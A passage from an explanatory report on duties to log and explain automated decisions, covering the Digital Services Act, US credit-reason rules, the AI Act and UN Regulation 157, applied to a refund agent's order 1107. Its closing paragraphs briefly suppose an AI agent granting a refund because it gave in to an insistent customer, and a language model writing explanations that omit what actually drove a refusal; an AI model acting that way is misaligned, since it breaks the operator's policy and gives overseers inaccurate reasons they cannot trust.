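- the user's options for redress

Article 17 also requires the statement to be precise enough for the user to use those options effectively. This is close to a test of adequacy, because it depends on what a reader can do with the statement. Brandes's small sample showed that the duty does not guarantee good statements. Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers this duty among others, but no one has to verify each statement before the platform sends it.

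The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which long predates language models, entitles a rejected credit applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires the lender's statement to be "specific" and give the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Of the duties discussed here, this comes closest to a legal requirement that stated reasons be faithful to how the decision was made.

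The commentary doesn't prescribe one way of finding the principal reason. For a scoring system that adds up points, it accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and also a comparison with all applicants. In either case, the lender picks the factors on which the rejected person fell furthest below the average. The two methods can disagree, as these invented scores show:

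| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average near the passing mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 (gap of 15) | 28 (gap of 8) |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 (gap of 10) | 30 (gap of 15) |

Income ranks first under one method and credit history under the other. Both answers are lawful, and both describe factors that the system scored. The choice of method matters more when a model's factors interact, because the model may not assign each factor a separate number of points.

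The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that choosing the nearest item from a sample form is not enough if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the law. The duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for algorithms.

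A language model that refused loans and wrote its own explanations would suit this rule poorly, because an explanation might omit something that influenced the refusal. A scoring formula that both determines the result and supplies the reasons would be much easier to defend.

### Recorders in automated cars

The AI Act's logging duties do not apply directly to cars. Vehicle rules are in Section B of Annex I, and the Act leaves the technical requirements for products listed there to each sector's laws. The amending regulation moved machinery to the same section.

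For cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver remains available, the main international rules are in UN Regulation 157. It requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, a recorder that makes an entry when certain events occur. They include:

- activation and deactivation of the system
- a demand that the driver take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as slowing to a stop when the driver does not respond
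- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry has the event type, date and time. The software version must be identifiable, and the manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation.

Some entries include a reason code. The recorder distinguishes a takeover demand caused by a planned event, such as an approaching motorway exit, from one caused by a system failure or an absent driver. For a deactivation, it records whether the driver used the switch, the steering wheel or a pedal. These codes help settle who was in control, which matters for liability. For an emergency manoeuvre, the recorder stores when it started and ended, but not why the car swerved instead of braking. To find that out, an investigator would need a log from the planner, such as the rule scores and priorities that a rulebook planner could record. Regulation 157 does not require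 such a log.

### Which duties would cover the refund agent

Almost none of these duties would apply to order 1107, because refunds are not among the uses listed in Annex III. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is listed, as the leasing federation Leaseurope's notice *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms. The same shop could therefore come under the strict rules if it let customers pay in instalments and used an AI system to decide who qualified.

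| Duty | What it requires | Routine check that reasons are true? | Applies to the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Log of events | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, with no record | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation on request | No | No |
| GDPR | Information about the logic of significant automated decisions | No | Probably not, for a $240 refund |
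| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Statement of reasons | Only in audits of very large platforms | No, but it could cover removed customer reviews |
| US credit law | Specific principal reasons | No, but they must be accurate | Only if it decides on credit |
| UN Regulation 157 | Log of events, with some reason codes | No | No |

If the shop serves customers in the EU, the AI Act's transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people do apply. They are already in force, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The agent's provider, which may be the shop itself, must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This duty does not require a record of the refund or the reason for it.

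If the other duties did apply, the full record of order 1107 would satisfy most of them. Its time, tool call and outcome would serve as an event log, and its facts, clauses and route for challenging the decision would cover most of what Article 17 requires. The American accuracy rule is harder to apply. The agent's stated reason would probably satisfy it if the agent simply had the wrong limit, but not if the agent gave in to an insistent customer, and the record can't show which happened. If the agent had refused the refund and written only "not in line with our refund policy", that reason would fail whatever the actual cause, because a reference to internal policy is not specific enough.
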